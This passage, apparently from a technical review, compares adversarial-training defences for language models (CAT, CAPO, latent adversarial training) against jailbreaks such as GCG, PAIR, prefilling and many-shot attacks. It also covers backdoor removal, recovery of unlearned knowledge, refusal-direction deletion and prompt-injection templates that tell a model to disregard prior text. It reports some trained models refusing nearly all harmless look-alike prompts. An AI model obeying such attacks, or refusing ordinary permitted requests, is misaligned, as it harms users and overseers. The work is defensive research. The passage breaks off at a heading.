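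They tested each model on 40 HarmBench requests that were not in the training data. Each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. Even if a model resists all 40, the attack's true success rate could be up to about 7%.

| Model | Adversarial training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | none | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% |
| | CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% |
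| | CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini 3.8B | none | 25% | 12.5% | 40% |
| | CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% |
| | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | none | 87.5% | 65% | 90% |
| | CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% |
| | CAPO | 20% | 0% | 7.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | none | 75% | 60% | 87.5% |
| | CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% |
| Llama 2 7B | none | 42.5% | 10% | 0% |
| | CAT | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| R2D2 | GCG suffixes | 0% | 0% | 60% |

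The protection extended to text attacks, although no suffix appeared in training. CAT cut GCG's success rate by 20 to 70 percentage points on every model, and AutoDAN almost stopped working.

Two other attacks failed against most of the trained models. One puts 64 examples of compliant answers before the request. Before training, it worked on every request to Mistral and 97.5% of requests to Zephyr. After CAT, it worked on none to either model, but it still succeeded 17.5% of the time against Phi-3 trained with CAPO. The other is a simple attack that adapts to the model. Its success rate on Phi-3 fell from 100% to 0% after training with either CAT or CAPO.

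Some of the paper's numbers conflict. The results table labels Zephyr's CAT row as CAPO, but the row's ability-test scores match those given for CAT elsewhere. A chart in the published version by Xhonneux and colleagues shows 0% for all three attacks on Zephyr trained with either CAT or CAPO. The same chart is the only source of results for CAPO on Mistral. For Llama 2 before adversarial training, the chart shows AutoDAN at 0% and PAIR at 10%, while the table reverses them. The chart is probably right, because HarmBench reports 0.5% and 9.3% for the same model. The main text also gives PAIR's success rate against R2D2 as 40%, while the table and chart both show 60%.

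### Where CAT failed

After CAT, PAIR still succeeded on 77.5% of requests to Mistral, down from 90%. On Phi-3 it succeeded 40% of the time both before and after. Attacks of this kind also defeated R2D2, so moving from tokens to embeddings wasn't enough by itself to stop readable, adaptive prompts.

But the perturbation set can't be the whole explanation, because CAPO uses the same kind of set and brought PAIR's success rate down to 7.5% on Mistral and 0% on Phi-3. On Phi-3, it did so with a much smaller radius than CAT, 0.05 instead of 0.3. CAPO also used a different loss and trained for 20 passes through the data instead of 5, and the experiments don't separate these causes.

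Part of the gain on Mistral comes from the model refusing more requests in general, which includes many harmful ones, whatever their form. Xhonneux and colleagues asked each model 40 harmless questions phrased like the harmful ones, such as a request for a story. Mistral answered all of them after CAT but only about 64% after CAPO.

### Does the attack matter?

Any of these gains could have come entirely from the extra refusal training rather than the embedding attack. To test this, Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma and Phi-3 with CAPO's loss but without shifting the inputs. They also tried negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model away from unwanted answers. The table shows the change in GCG's success rate, in percentage points.

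| Model | CAPO, with attacks | Same loss, no attacks | NPO, no attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | −52.5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| Phi-3-Mini 3.8B | −25 | +2.5 | −2.5 |

Training without attacks changed the result by at most one request out of 40. This comparison, which was missing for R2D2, is good evidence that the shifted embeddings caused the improvement against GCG. The control doesn't cover PAIR or AutoDAN attacks or CAT training, and it doesn't compare the attack with random shifts of the same size. Goodfellow and colleagues found that such noise hardly helped on images, but that may not hold for embeddings in a language model.

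Xhonneux and colleagues also checked that the training hadn't damaged the gradients. A model can look robust because gradient attacks get stuck on it, even though other methods can still easily find bad inputs. They ran the embedding attack without the radius limit on the trained versions of Gemma and Phi-3, and within 200 steps it made the harmful answers almost certain, which showed that the gradients still worked. It also showed that anyone with the weights can still break the models with an unlimited embedding attack. Inside the training radius, the trained models resisted better than the originals.

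### The correlation of 0.99

If resistance to embedding attacks predicts resistance to text attacks, a trainer can judge progress with embedding attacks, which take less compute. Xhonneux and colleagues tested this on versions of Gemma trained with CAPO. For each version, they measured the loss that remained after an embedding attack and after GCG. A high loss means the attack failed to make the harmful answer probable. The two losses had a correlation of 0.99 (p = 0.0075), and the researchers concluded that continuous training can be a reliable proxy for training on text attacks.

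That conclusion rests on about four models. The paper doesn't give the number, but it can be inferred from the p-value. With four points, the two-sided p-value of a correlation r is exactly 1 − |r|, so a correlation of 0.9925, which rounds to 0.99, gives a p-value of 0.0075. The same correlation would give about 0.0008 with five points and about 0.08 with three. A related chart in the paper also shows four radii, from 0.0125 to 0.1.

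All four models were versions of Gemma, and at least one was useless. At one end of the range, the loss remaining after GCG was 14.9, and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, was near zero, when guessing would score about 25%. A model in that state gives a low probability to almost any sensible sentence, including a harmful one, so both attacks leave a high loss for reasons unrelated to safety. One such extreme point can produce a high correlation on its own. The paper is also inconsistent about which end of the range was broken. According to its main text, larger radii made the models less useful, but its appendix reports the opposite.

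*Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the CAT paper, reports a much larger test. The team ran six text attacks on 33 open models with 300 harmful requests, and counted a request as broken if any of 727 attack prompts worked. The success rate of embedding attacks had a linear correlation of 0.87 with this combined rate, so the two are related, but less closely than a correlation of 0.99 would imply.

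Plain requests with no attack ranked the models better than embedding attacks did. Across model families, the rank correlation with the combined rate was 0.94 for plain requests and no higher than 0.90 for embedding attacks or a third low-compute method. Beyer and colleagues found embedding attacks more useful for ranking when there were fewer than 50 requests, because a fairly safe model may then comply with none of the plain ones. These correlations also can't show that training on embedding attacks causes resistance to text attacks, because models with better safety training will tend to do well on every test.

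### What later studies found

Three later studies retrained models with CAT as a baseline for their own methods, so the researchers had less reason to tune it carefully. *MixAT* (2025) combines embedding attacks with paraphrased requests. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) gives the hardest training examples more weight. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* adds a loss term that depends on the embedding table. The table shows GCG's success rate before and after CAT.

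| Model | Xhonneux and colleagues | *MixAT* | *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 75% → 5% | 85% → 12.5% | not tested | 77.5% → 22.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | not tested | 74.6% → 7.4% | 87.5% → 32.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5% → 5% | not tested | 41.0% → 23.6% | 32.5% → 32.5% |
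| Llama 3 8B | not tested | 47.5% → 7.5% | 11.2% → 3.4% | 10% → 22.5% |

The main result holds up on models that started out easy to attack. On Zephyr and Mistral, GCG's success rate fell by at least 55 points in every group's tests. The gains were smaller and less consistent on the Llama models, which already had stronger safety training. Zhang and colleagues found no gain on Llama 2 and a worse result on Llama 3. The Llama 3 attacks succeeded on 9 of 40 requests, up from 4, but this increase could be chance.

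Some of the variation comes from the tests, because results also differ when different groups test the same weights. Xhonneux and colleagues released their trained models and reported a GCG success rate of 5% on their Llama 2. Zhang and colleagues measured 30% on the same model. The attack therefore succeeded on 2 of 40 requests in one test and 12 of 40 in the other, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The groups may have used different requests or run the attack differently.

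PAIR results vary even more. On the released Zephyr model, Xhonneux and colleagues had reported a PAIR success rate of 10%, but *MixAT* found 42.5%, and 55% on a version retrained from the public code. On Llama 3, PAIR's success rate was 67.5% before CAT and 70% after, so CAT didn't help. Yet *MixAT* measured only 7.5% for PAIR on R2D2, where HarmBench had found 48% and Xhonneux and colleagues 60%. PAIR's strength can change with its settings and with the language model that writes its prompts. The original claim that CAT resists PAIR far better than R2D2 does was based on rates of 10% and 60%, but *MixAT* found the reverse order, with 42.5% for CAT and 7.5% for R2D2.

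*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* reports the most favourable replication, on six models. It used 100 requests with five attempts each, and PAIR's success rate fell on every model. On a newer version of Mistral 7B it fell from 56% to 12.2%, so the original failure on Mistral didn't recur. But that model became much less useful. A judge model preferred its answers to an older OpenAI model's 91% of the time before CAT and only 16% afterwards. Qwen2.5 7B kept far more of its quality, dropping from 91% to 77%, while PAIR's success rate fell from 46.2% to 15.2%. A low attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without a measure of usefulness.

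CAPO's results were harder to reproduce. When Zhang and colleagues retrained Mistral with it, GCG succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 20% in the original chart, and the model complied with 67.5% of harmful requests even without an attack. But on Llama 2, all four of their tests had a success rate of zero after CAPO. The Mistral result may be partly due to missing details in the original paper, which lists no CAPO settings for that model and prints the letter X in place of the value of one important setting.

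An attacker can also try several methods and needs only one to work, so *MixAT* counted the requests for which at least one of its attacks succeeded. The rate was 70% for the released Zephyr model, down from 100% before adversarial training, and 82.5% for Llama 3 after CAT, down from 90%.

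## Attacking activations inside the network

Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the attack from the embeddings to the activations deeper in the network.

The attacker usually works on the residual stream, a vector for each token that starts as the token's embedding. Each layer reads this vector and adds to it. The attacker adds a shift δ to the output of f, the part of the network up to the attacked layer. For a text x, the model then computes g(f(x) + δ) instead of g(f(x)), where g is the rest of the network.

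In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) aimed to protect models from failures that developers haven't found, rather than from attackers with access to the activations. One example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't train on it, but a search over activations may still find the internal state that the trigger would produce.

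Suppose the first part of the bread assistant turns a single number e into two activations, e and max(0, e − 1). The second part multiplies the second activation by 4 and subtracts 1 to get a compliance score. An ordinary request for a soup recipe has e = 0.5, so the second activation is 0, the score is −1 and the assistant complies with probability 0.27. An embedding attack with radius 0.2 can raise e only to 0.7, where the second activation and the gradient are both still 0, so the search has no direction to follow. A latent attack with the same radius can raise the second activation directly to 0.2, which raises the probability to 0.45. An unusual prompt with e = 1.5 would raise the probability to 0.73, and training on the latent attack could reduce that weakness before anyone discovered the prompt.

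This freedom can also waste training. A latent attack would push the second activation below zero if that raised the score, even though no prompt can make that activation negative. To keep attacks away from irrelevant states, Casper and colleagues clipped the shifted activations to the range of values in the current batch.

### Two goals for the attacker

In untargeted LAT, the attacker raises the loss on the correct output y and the trainer lowers the same loss:

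$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

This is the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues with the shift moved inside the network. The weight update changes both f and g.

Casper and colleagues tested latent adversarial training on Llama 2 7B Chat. They first trained the model on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable texts and planted eight backdoors, each a keyword that triggered a nonsense string. They then trained it on desirable text alone, using one of three perturbations: latent attacks at layer 4 of 32, embedding attacks or random latent shifts. On BeaverTails, a dataset of harmless and harmful answers, latent attacks were better than embedding attacks at making the model forget harmful text but worse at removing the backdoors. On a second dataset, latent attacks were better at removing the same backdoors. Under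 some settings, all three methods made a backdoor stronger. The team measured losses on fixed texts and didn't test jailbreaks.

Targeted LAT appeared later in 2024, in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues. The attacker now aims for a particular bad output ỹ, and the trainer teaches the model to give the good output y despite the shift:

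$$\delta_i^{*}=\arg\min_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,\tilde{y}_i\big),\qquad \min_{\theta}\sum_i L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i^{*}),\,y_i\big)$$

For jailbreaks, Sheshadri and colleagues used an attack loss with two terms, one that raises the probability of a harmful answer and one that lowers the probability of a refusal. Xhonneux and colleagues had used only the first term in their embedding attack.

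### Which positions and layers to shift

The attacker optimises δ on the prompt followed by the harmful answer, and the trainer then updates the weights on the same prompt followed by the safe answer. A shift fitted to the fourth word of the harmful answer would therefore be applied to the fourth word of the safe one, where it may not fit. To avoid this mismatch, Sheshadri and colleagues shifted activations only at the prompt's positions. This also prevents the attacker from dictating the answer directly, because a large enough shift at an answer position near the end of the network could force the next word whatever the prompt was.

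They also found that attacking several layers usually worked better than attacking one. After trying different sets, they settled on four layers spaced evenly through the network. The attacker optimises all four shifts together, each within its own radius. With a single shared radius, the attacker could put the whole shift into the weakest layer, and the model would get little training against shifts at the others.

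### Jailbreak tests on Llama 2 and Llama 3

Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct with attacks at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. The "LAT" models in their jailbreak results combined these attacks with refusal training and embedding attacks. They trained each version with three random seeds and ran six tests, one of which used plain harmful requests. In the prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer and the model continues from there. The many-shot attack puts many examples of compliance in the prompt, and the team combined it with GCG.

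The table gives average results for Llama 3. All rows except the last are attack success rates.

| Test | Original | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
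| MMLU score | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

Training under attack lowered the success rate of prefilling, the strongest attack on the original model, by 42 percentage points. Refusal training alone lowered it by 35. Training under attack made the clearest difference against PAIR, which had become more successful after refusal training alone. It also lowered the MMLU score by 2.5 points, while refusal training alone did not reduce it.

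These results don't show how much the latent attacks contributed, because the team didn't train a Llama 3 with embedding attacks alone. They did train such a Llama 2, and it was already hard to break:

| Attack on Llama 2 | Original | R2D2 | Embedding attacks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 17.7% | 6.5% | 3.0% |
| Prefilling | 27.7% | 7.3% | 4.3% |
| AutoPrompt | 8.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| GCG | 16.8% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
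| Many-shot with GCG | 20.8% | 2.6% | 0.0% |

Adding latent attacks gave the best average robustness on Llama 2, but it could lower these rates by at most 4.3 points. There was more room for improvement under HarmBench's stricter classifier, which counted 17.7% of PAIR attacks and 14.6% of prefilling attacks on the embedding-trained model as successful. The methods ranked similarly under both judges. Sheshadri and colleagues read the answers themselves and estimated that in some cases most of the recorded successes were false positives, so even the lower rates may be too high.

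They also trained Llama 3 with an untargeted attacker, which only made refusals less likely. This harmed general performance less than training with a targeted attacker did. It protected the model about as well or slightly worse against most attacks, but much worse against prefilling and GCG. Both of these attacks push the model toward a specific compliant opening, which the untargeted attacker does not optimize for.

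The trained Llama 3 still answered 99.8% of harmless requests that GPT-4 had written in the style of harmful ones. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 8B on a harder set of 1,000 harmless prompts that look harmful and that models often refuse. Qwen3 8B refused 53% of them before training and 99% after standard targeted LAT. Merzouk and colleagues used LAT as a baseline for their own method, so they may not have tuned it to avoid refusals. But a model that answers ordinary questions and scores well on MMLU can still refuse almost everything that resembles a harmful request.

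### Removing backdoors

Targeted LAT gave more consistent results on backdoors than untargeted LAT. Sheshadri and colleagues tested it on five models that other researchers had backdoored to give harmful answers when the prompt contained a trigger. The team trained the models as if they knew roughly what the bad behaviour was but not the trigger. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of one answer relative to another, with and without latent attacks at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28.

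A separate model then scored the answers for safety, with higher scores for safer answers. The table shows the four backdoors with complete figures.

| Backdoor | Trigger: original | Trigger: DPO | Trigger: DPO with LAT | No trigger: DPO with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| B | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| C | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| D | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

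Latent attacks made a large difference every time. On the fifth model, DPO alone strengthened the backdoor, while DPO with latent attacks and some guesses at the trigger reached a score of 2.4. Without the guesses, adding latent attacks to DPO lowered MMLU scores by less than one point.

The last column of the table shows that the trigger still lowered the score after LAT, by 1.1 to 1.7 points on three models and by 3.9 on backdoor C, so the backdoors were not completely gone. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore go too far when they suggest that LAT solves the problem of "sleeper agents", backdoored models that ordinary safety training fails to fix. The method also needs examples of the kind of harm to look for, which a developer may not have.

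### Unlearning

Unlearning trains a model to lose particular knowledge. The attacker tries to recover that knowledge by shifting activations, and the trainer updates the model so that the attack fails.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat to unlearn the Harry Potter books. GPT-4 rated the model's answers for familiarity with the books, on a scale from 0 to 1. In Spanish, familiarity fell from 0.683 to 0.038 with ordinary unlearning and to 0.012 with latent attacks. When the prompt contained a plot summary, it fell from 0.575 to 0.116 with ordinary unlearning and to 0.039 with latent attacks. Latent attacks lowered the MMLU score from 45.6% to 43.9%.

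In a second experiment, researchers tried to remove dangerous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr 7B. One method, gradient ascent, trains the model to give low probability to texts on the unwanted subject. It lowered the biology score from 62.5% to 37.4% on its own and to 26.9% with latent attacks, close to the 25% expected from random guessing on the multiple-choice test.

The team then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining each model on two examples, up to 20 times. The biology score rose back to 63.0% without latent attacks and 55.4% with them. Across both subjects and two unlearning methods, retraining recovered an average of 74.7% of the lost score without latent attacks and 59.9% with them. Two examples can't teach a model biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights, although LAT made it harder to recover.

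### Choosing the layer and the radius

Researchers still choose the layer and the radius mostly by trial and error. Casper and colleagues found LAT sensitive to the layer and saw no principled way to pick a radius. They settled on fairly early layers, such as layer 4 of 32 in Llama 2 and layer 3 of 24 in a text classifier. Duddu and He, in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), used LAT to stop models from repeating private inputs. They attacked one layer and tuned their settings with an extensive grid search. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) attacked the embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24 with a radius of 6. Merzouk and colleagues used the same settings but also attacked layer 30.

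The radius of a latent attack is hard to interpret without knowing which layer is attacked, because later layers can magnify the shift in activations. In one unlearning method, Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model to scramble its activations at a chosen layer. They needed a smaller radius for attacks two layers earlier, because otherwise the attacker prevented the model from unlearning at all.

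The usual limit also treats all directions alike, although activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Casper and colleagues adjusted for this and saw no clear difference. Sheshadri and colleagues rescaled the shifts in a version of the Harry Potter experiment. The model forgot less, but latent attacks no longer lowered its MMLU score. They also changed which weights were trained, so the rescaling may not have caused these differences.

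Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, object to using a radius because harmful internal states may lie outside any small ball around the normal ones. Their method alternates between training the first third of the layers to bring back harmful answers and training the second third to block them. The attack has no radius, but it can only change weights that all prompts share, while LAT makes a separate shift for each prompt. An unlimited embedding attack succeeded on 95.3% of requests to the original Gemma 2 9B and on 49.2% after this training. Easley and Farquhar didn't compare their method with LAT, so the result doesn't show whether dropping the radius is an improvement.

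Merzouk and colleagues used no harmful requests in their training data. They trained Qwen3 8B to disagree with 66 undesirable statements about itself, such as "I insult people", while latent attacks pushed it to agree. Jailbreak success rates fell to nearly zero. On Mistral 7B, eight training steps with the same settings cut GCG's success rate from 78% to 3% and PAIR's from 73% to 25%. Plain harmful requests still succeeded 33% of the time, down from 79%, so the trained model, like R2D2, resisted GCG better than it resisted plain requests.

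When they attacked one layer at a time on Qwen3, attacks on layers 8 to 16 reduced success rates most. Attacks on the embeddings or the final layers helped much less. A larger radius always helped, but the gains were small beyond 1, well below the 6 they used. They suggest that the middle layers represent the meaning of a statement, after the network has processed its wording and before it has determined an output.

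This comparison measured only attack success, which can also fall when a model is damaged. In the same study, training on irrelevant or randomly labelled statements eventually lowered attack success too, but it made the models far less capable. The middle layers may therefore be the best place to teach a model to refuse, or they may just be where training changes its behaviour fastest.

### Why embedding attacks can still work

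Xhonneux and colleagues attacked only the embeddings during training, but this still greatly reduced GCG's success rate. Their result seems to conflict with the weak result for embeddings on Qwen3, but several differences between the studies could explain the discrepancy.

The training data may matter most. Xhonneux and colleagues trained on harmful requests, so even a small shift in a request's word vectors gave the model practice on the kind of text it would later have to refuse. A model trained on statements about personality would have to generalise much further to refuse such requests. Anything the two tasks share inside the network is more likely to be an abstract feature in the middle layers than a similarity between word vectors.

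The radius may also have put the embedding attacks on Qwen3 at a disadvantage. Merzouk and colleagues used a radius of 6 throughout, while Xhonneux and colleagues allowed shifts of at most 30% of the average embedding length. Embeddings are usually much shorter than activations deeper in the network, so a shift of 6 could leave little of the original word in a token's embedding but be moderate in a middle layer. A fair comparison would tune the radius separately for each layer.

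Experiments that compare the two kinds of training directly don't agree on which is better. He and colleagues trained models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then attacked them with GCG suffixes. Latent training protected all three models better:

| Model | GCG success after embedding training | GCG success after latent training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35% | 10% |
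| Pythia 1.4B | 19% | 14% |

However, the latent version updated all the weights, while the embedding version updated less than 1% of them. That difference alone could explain the gap. The latent version was also 2 to 3 points less accurate on unmodified reviews.

Embedding training did better in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025). They computed a "refusal direction", the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, and removed it from the activations throughout the network. With it removed, Llama 2 7B Chat refused 20.4% of 520 harmful requests, a version trained with attacks at layer 4 refused 16.9%, and one trained with embedding attacks refused 38.1%. The difference between the first two could be chance, but the advantage of embedding training is clear.

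Abbas and colleagues explain this by saying that refusal had become more concentrated. In the latent-trained model, two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the difference between harmful and harmless requests, compared with about 54% in the original model and 49% after embedding training. Deleting a single direction therefore removed more of the mechanism behind the model's refusals. The latent-trained model did resist deletion of the original model's refusal direction better than the original model did. An attacker needs the weights to delete a direction, so this weakness matters mainly for models that anyone can download.

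A trainer can attack the embeddings and hidden layers at the same time. On Qwen3, attacking the embeddings and layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together reached a given success rate in fewer training steps than attacking any single layer.

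## How many attack steps to run

The trainer has to decide how many attack steps to run before each weight update. With too few steps, the attack misses inputs on which the model fails, but every extra step uses computation that could have gone into more weight updates.

### Reaching the edge of the permitted region

A search that starts at the original input and takes K steps of length α can move a distance of at most Kα. It can therefore use the whole permitted region only if

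$$K\alpha \ge \varepsilon$$

where ε is the radius. In the earlier refusal example, the radius was 1 and each step had length 0.4, so two steps covered only 0.8 and the third reached the edge. Some searches start from a random point inside the region instead. The worst input may then lie on the opposite side, up to 2ε away. Paths also bend, so it is sensible to allow more than the minimum.

If Kα is smaller than ε, the attack's effective radius is Kα rather than ε. Adding steps then makes the attack larger as well as more accurate, so comparing step counts can't separate the two effects.

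In CAT, each signed step changes every number in the embedding by α, so a step on an embedding of k numbers has length α√k. Mistral 7B has 4,096 numbers in each embedding and Xhonneux and colleagues set α to 0.0001, so each step has length 0.0064 and ten steps cover at most 0.064. The radius was 5% of the average embedding length, so ten steps can reach the edge only if that average is 1.28 or less. For Zephyr, with the same step size and a radius of 7.5%, the average must be 0.85 or less. The published settings don't include the average lengths, so anyone using the settings on another model should measure its embeddings first.

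GCG has no radius, but a similar rule applies. It changes at most one token per step, so replacing a whole 20-token suffix takes at least 20 steps. R2D2 runs five steps at a time, which is enough only because each run continues an earlier search.

### When more steps help

Once the search can reach the edge of the allowed region, which has radius ε, extra steps help only if the loss surface curves. If the loss is linear within the region, one step of length ε already reaches the point of highest loss.

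Suppose an attacker can shift two activations in the bread assistant by amounts a and b, within a total distance of 1. The assistant's score for answering a soup request is −1 + a + 2ab. At the start, a is zero, so changing b has no effect and the gradient points entirely along a. An attacker who takes a single step of length 1 therefore changes only a. An attacker who takes steps of length 0.5 recomputes the gradient after the first step, when b affects the score, so the second step changes both a and b.

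| Search | Final shift (a, b) | Score | Probability of answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | (0, 0) | −1.00 | 0.27 |
| 1 step of length 1 | (1.00, 0) | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 steps of length 0.5 | (0.85, 0.35) | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| 3 steps of length 0.5 | (0.86, 0.51) | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 4 steps of length 0.5 | (0.83, 0.56) | 0.76 | 0.68 |

The highest score in the region is 0.76. One step achieves 57% of the possible increase, two steps 83% and three steps 99%, so a fourth step adds almost nothing.

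The loss surface is closer to linear over a short distance, so an attack within a small radius usually needs fewer steps, as Mądry and colleagues found on images. But training also changes the surface, so a step count that suits the original model may not suit the trained one.

### Step counts in published recipes

The lowest step counts come from work meant to speed up training. *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Liu and He, 2024) used one step on embeddings to train BERT, an older language model, as a text classifier. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) used one step on pixels to train image classifiers. The table compares the attacks used in training with those used for testing.

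| Work | What the training attack changes | Steps in training | Attack in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | Suffix tokens | 5 per visit | GCG, usually 500 steps |
| Xhonneux and colleagues, CAT and CAPO | Embeddings | 10 | GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR; embedding attack with no radius limit |
| Chen and colleagues, side experiment | Ten inserted embeddings | 5 or 10 | Six fixed text templates |
| He and colleagues, LAT baseline | Activations | 8 | GCG |
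| Yang and colleagues | Embeddings | 1 | Word and character changes |
| de Jorge and colleagues | Pixels | 1 | PGD, 50 steps from each of 10 starting points |

Each GCG step in the table takes far more computation than a step on embeddings or activations. A latent step can also update perturbations at several layers together, because a single backward pass gives the gradients at all of them. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* reports that training Llama 2 with embedding attacks took 9 times as many passes as refusal training alone, and that the ratio was still 9 after adding attacks on four hidden layers.

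Testing should use many more attack steps than training. Training repeats the search for hundreds of updates, and each search only has to find an attack strong enough for the model to learn from. Testing is meant to find the worst case for one finished model, and a real attacker can keep searching until an attack works. If training and testing both use ten steps, a good test result may only mean that the model has learned to resist ten-step searches.

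### One step against ten in CAPO

Xhonneux and colleagues made the most direct comparison on a chat model. They trained Gemma 2B with CAPO, once with ten attack steps and once with a single step equal in size to the radius, keeping the other settings the same. The table shows the change from the original model in percentage points. ARC is a set of school science questions with an easy and a hard part.

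| Test | One step | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| GCG success rate | −62.5 | −52.5 |
| MMLU | −2.5 | −1.4 |
| ARC, easy | −4.6 | −2.6 |
| ARC, hard | −5.0 | −4.4 |

GCG succeeded on 3 of 40 requests after one-step training and 7 of 40 after ten-step training, a difference that chance could easily produce. The one-step model lost slightly more ability on all three tests, but those gaps are also small, and the paper gives only one result for each setting, so they may not be repeatable.

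The experiment shows that one-step training can work about as well as ten-step training against GCG, at least on this small model, but not that the one-step model is equally robust in general. Xhonneux and colleagues called the experiment preliminary. Because attacks took so much computation, they tested the one-step model only with GCG, and not with PAIR or a multi-step embedding attack. The missing embedding attack matters more, because in image models multi-step attacks expose the typical failure of one-step training.

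### Do one step and many steps point the same way?

Yang and colleagues compared the perturbations that one-step and multi-step attacks produced in BERT's embeddings for 1,000 film reviews from a test set. The two perturbations had the same sign in more than 90% of dimensions, while unrelated perturbations would match in about 50%. Agreement was especially high on a model that had already had multi-step adversarial training. The team concluded that the extra steps were redundant.

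Two lists of plus and minus signs that match in 90% of places have a cosine similarity of only 0.8, where 1 would mean identical directions. The shifts themselves could be more similar than that if most of the mismatches are in very small numbers, because the count treats small and large numbers the same.

A bigger limitation is that Yang and colleagues measured the agreement on only two models, one with ordinary training and one with multi-step adversarial training. If one-step training makes the two kinds of attack diverge, the divergence will appear in a model trained with one step, which they did not test. The task was also simple, since a review classifier chooses between only two labels. An attack on a chat model has to raise the probability of a whole sequence of words, and the loss surface for that task may curve more.

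The training results are better evidence. BERT models trained with one attack step resisted attacks made of real text better than models with four other defences. Some of those attacks, such as TextFooler, replace words with synonyms and use only the model's output, so misleading gradients couldn't have stopped them.

One-step training also leaves computation for more passes through the data. Yang and colleagues count T + 1 backward passes per example when the attack takes T steps, one for each step and one for the weight update. A ten-step attack therefore needs 11 backward passes per example and a one-step attack needs 2, so one-step training could go through the data more than five times as often with the same total number of backward passes. A comparison at equal numbers of passes through the data, like the one on Gemma, does not reflect this advantage.

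### Five steps against ten in a prompt-injection defence

Chen and colleagues tried embedding attacks before settling on readable injections for *SecPO*. They added ten embeddings to each injected instruction and tried three positions for them. The embeddings started as common words such as "the" and "and", and were optimised for five or ten steps to make Llama 3.1 8B follow the injection. They then updated the model with DPO to prefer the answer to the user's real request.

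| Training | Attack steps | Attack success | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.1% | 46.5% | 82.9% |
| Fixed text injections | – | 1.8% | 46.7% | 84.4% |
| Embeddings at random positions | 5 | 7.0% | 45.3% | 82.6% |
| | 10 | 4.4% | 40.4% | 79.8% |
| Embeddings between sentences | 5 | 3.3% | 45.2% | 83.0% |
| | 10 | 2.2% | 25.9% | 69.7% |
| Embeddings at the end | 5 | 4.4% | 46.7% | 83.5% |
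| | 10 | 2.2% | 38.9% | 80.4% |

Doubling the steps cut attack success by a third to a half in every position. It also lowered the model's scores, most when the embeddings were placed between sentences, where MMLU-Pro fell by 19 points. All six versions did worse than training on fixed text injections, so Chen and colleagues gave up on embedding attacks.

The success rates are hard to interpret because they come from six fixed text templates, not from embedding attacks or any search against the trained model. The templates include appending the injected instruction to a document and telling the model to disregard what came before. An attack counted as successful if any of the six worked. Training on fixed text injections prepares a model well for this test but not for an attacker who adapts. The model trained this way obeyed only 1.8% of the template injections, but between 84.6% and 95.1%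 under three adaptive attacks. The experiment therefore can't show whether five or ten embedding steps protect better against an attacker who adapts.

Running more steps also allowed a larger attack. Chen and colleagues list a learning rate but no radius, so nothing limited how far the embeddings could move. In early steps, their optimiser, AdamW, changes each number by roughly the learning rate, so ten steps could move an embedding about twice as far as five. This may explain why extra steps did so much more harm here than in CAPO, where the radius was the same for one step and ten. The harm to the model may also explain part of the drop in attack success, since a model that has become worse at following instructions will follow fewer injected ones.

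### Catastrophic overfitting

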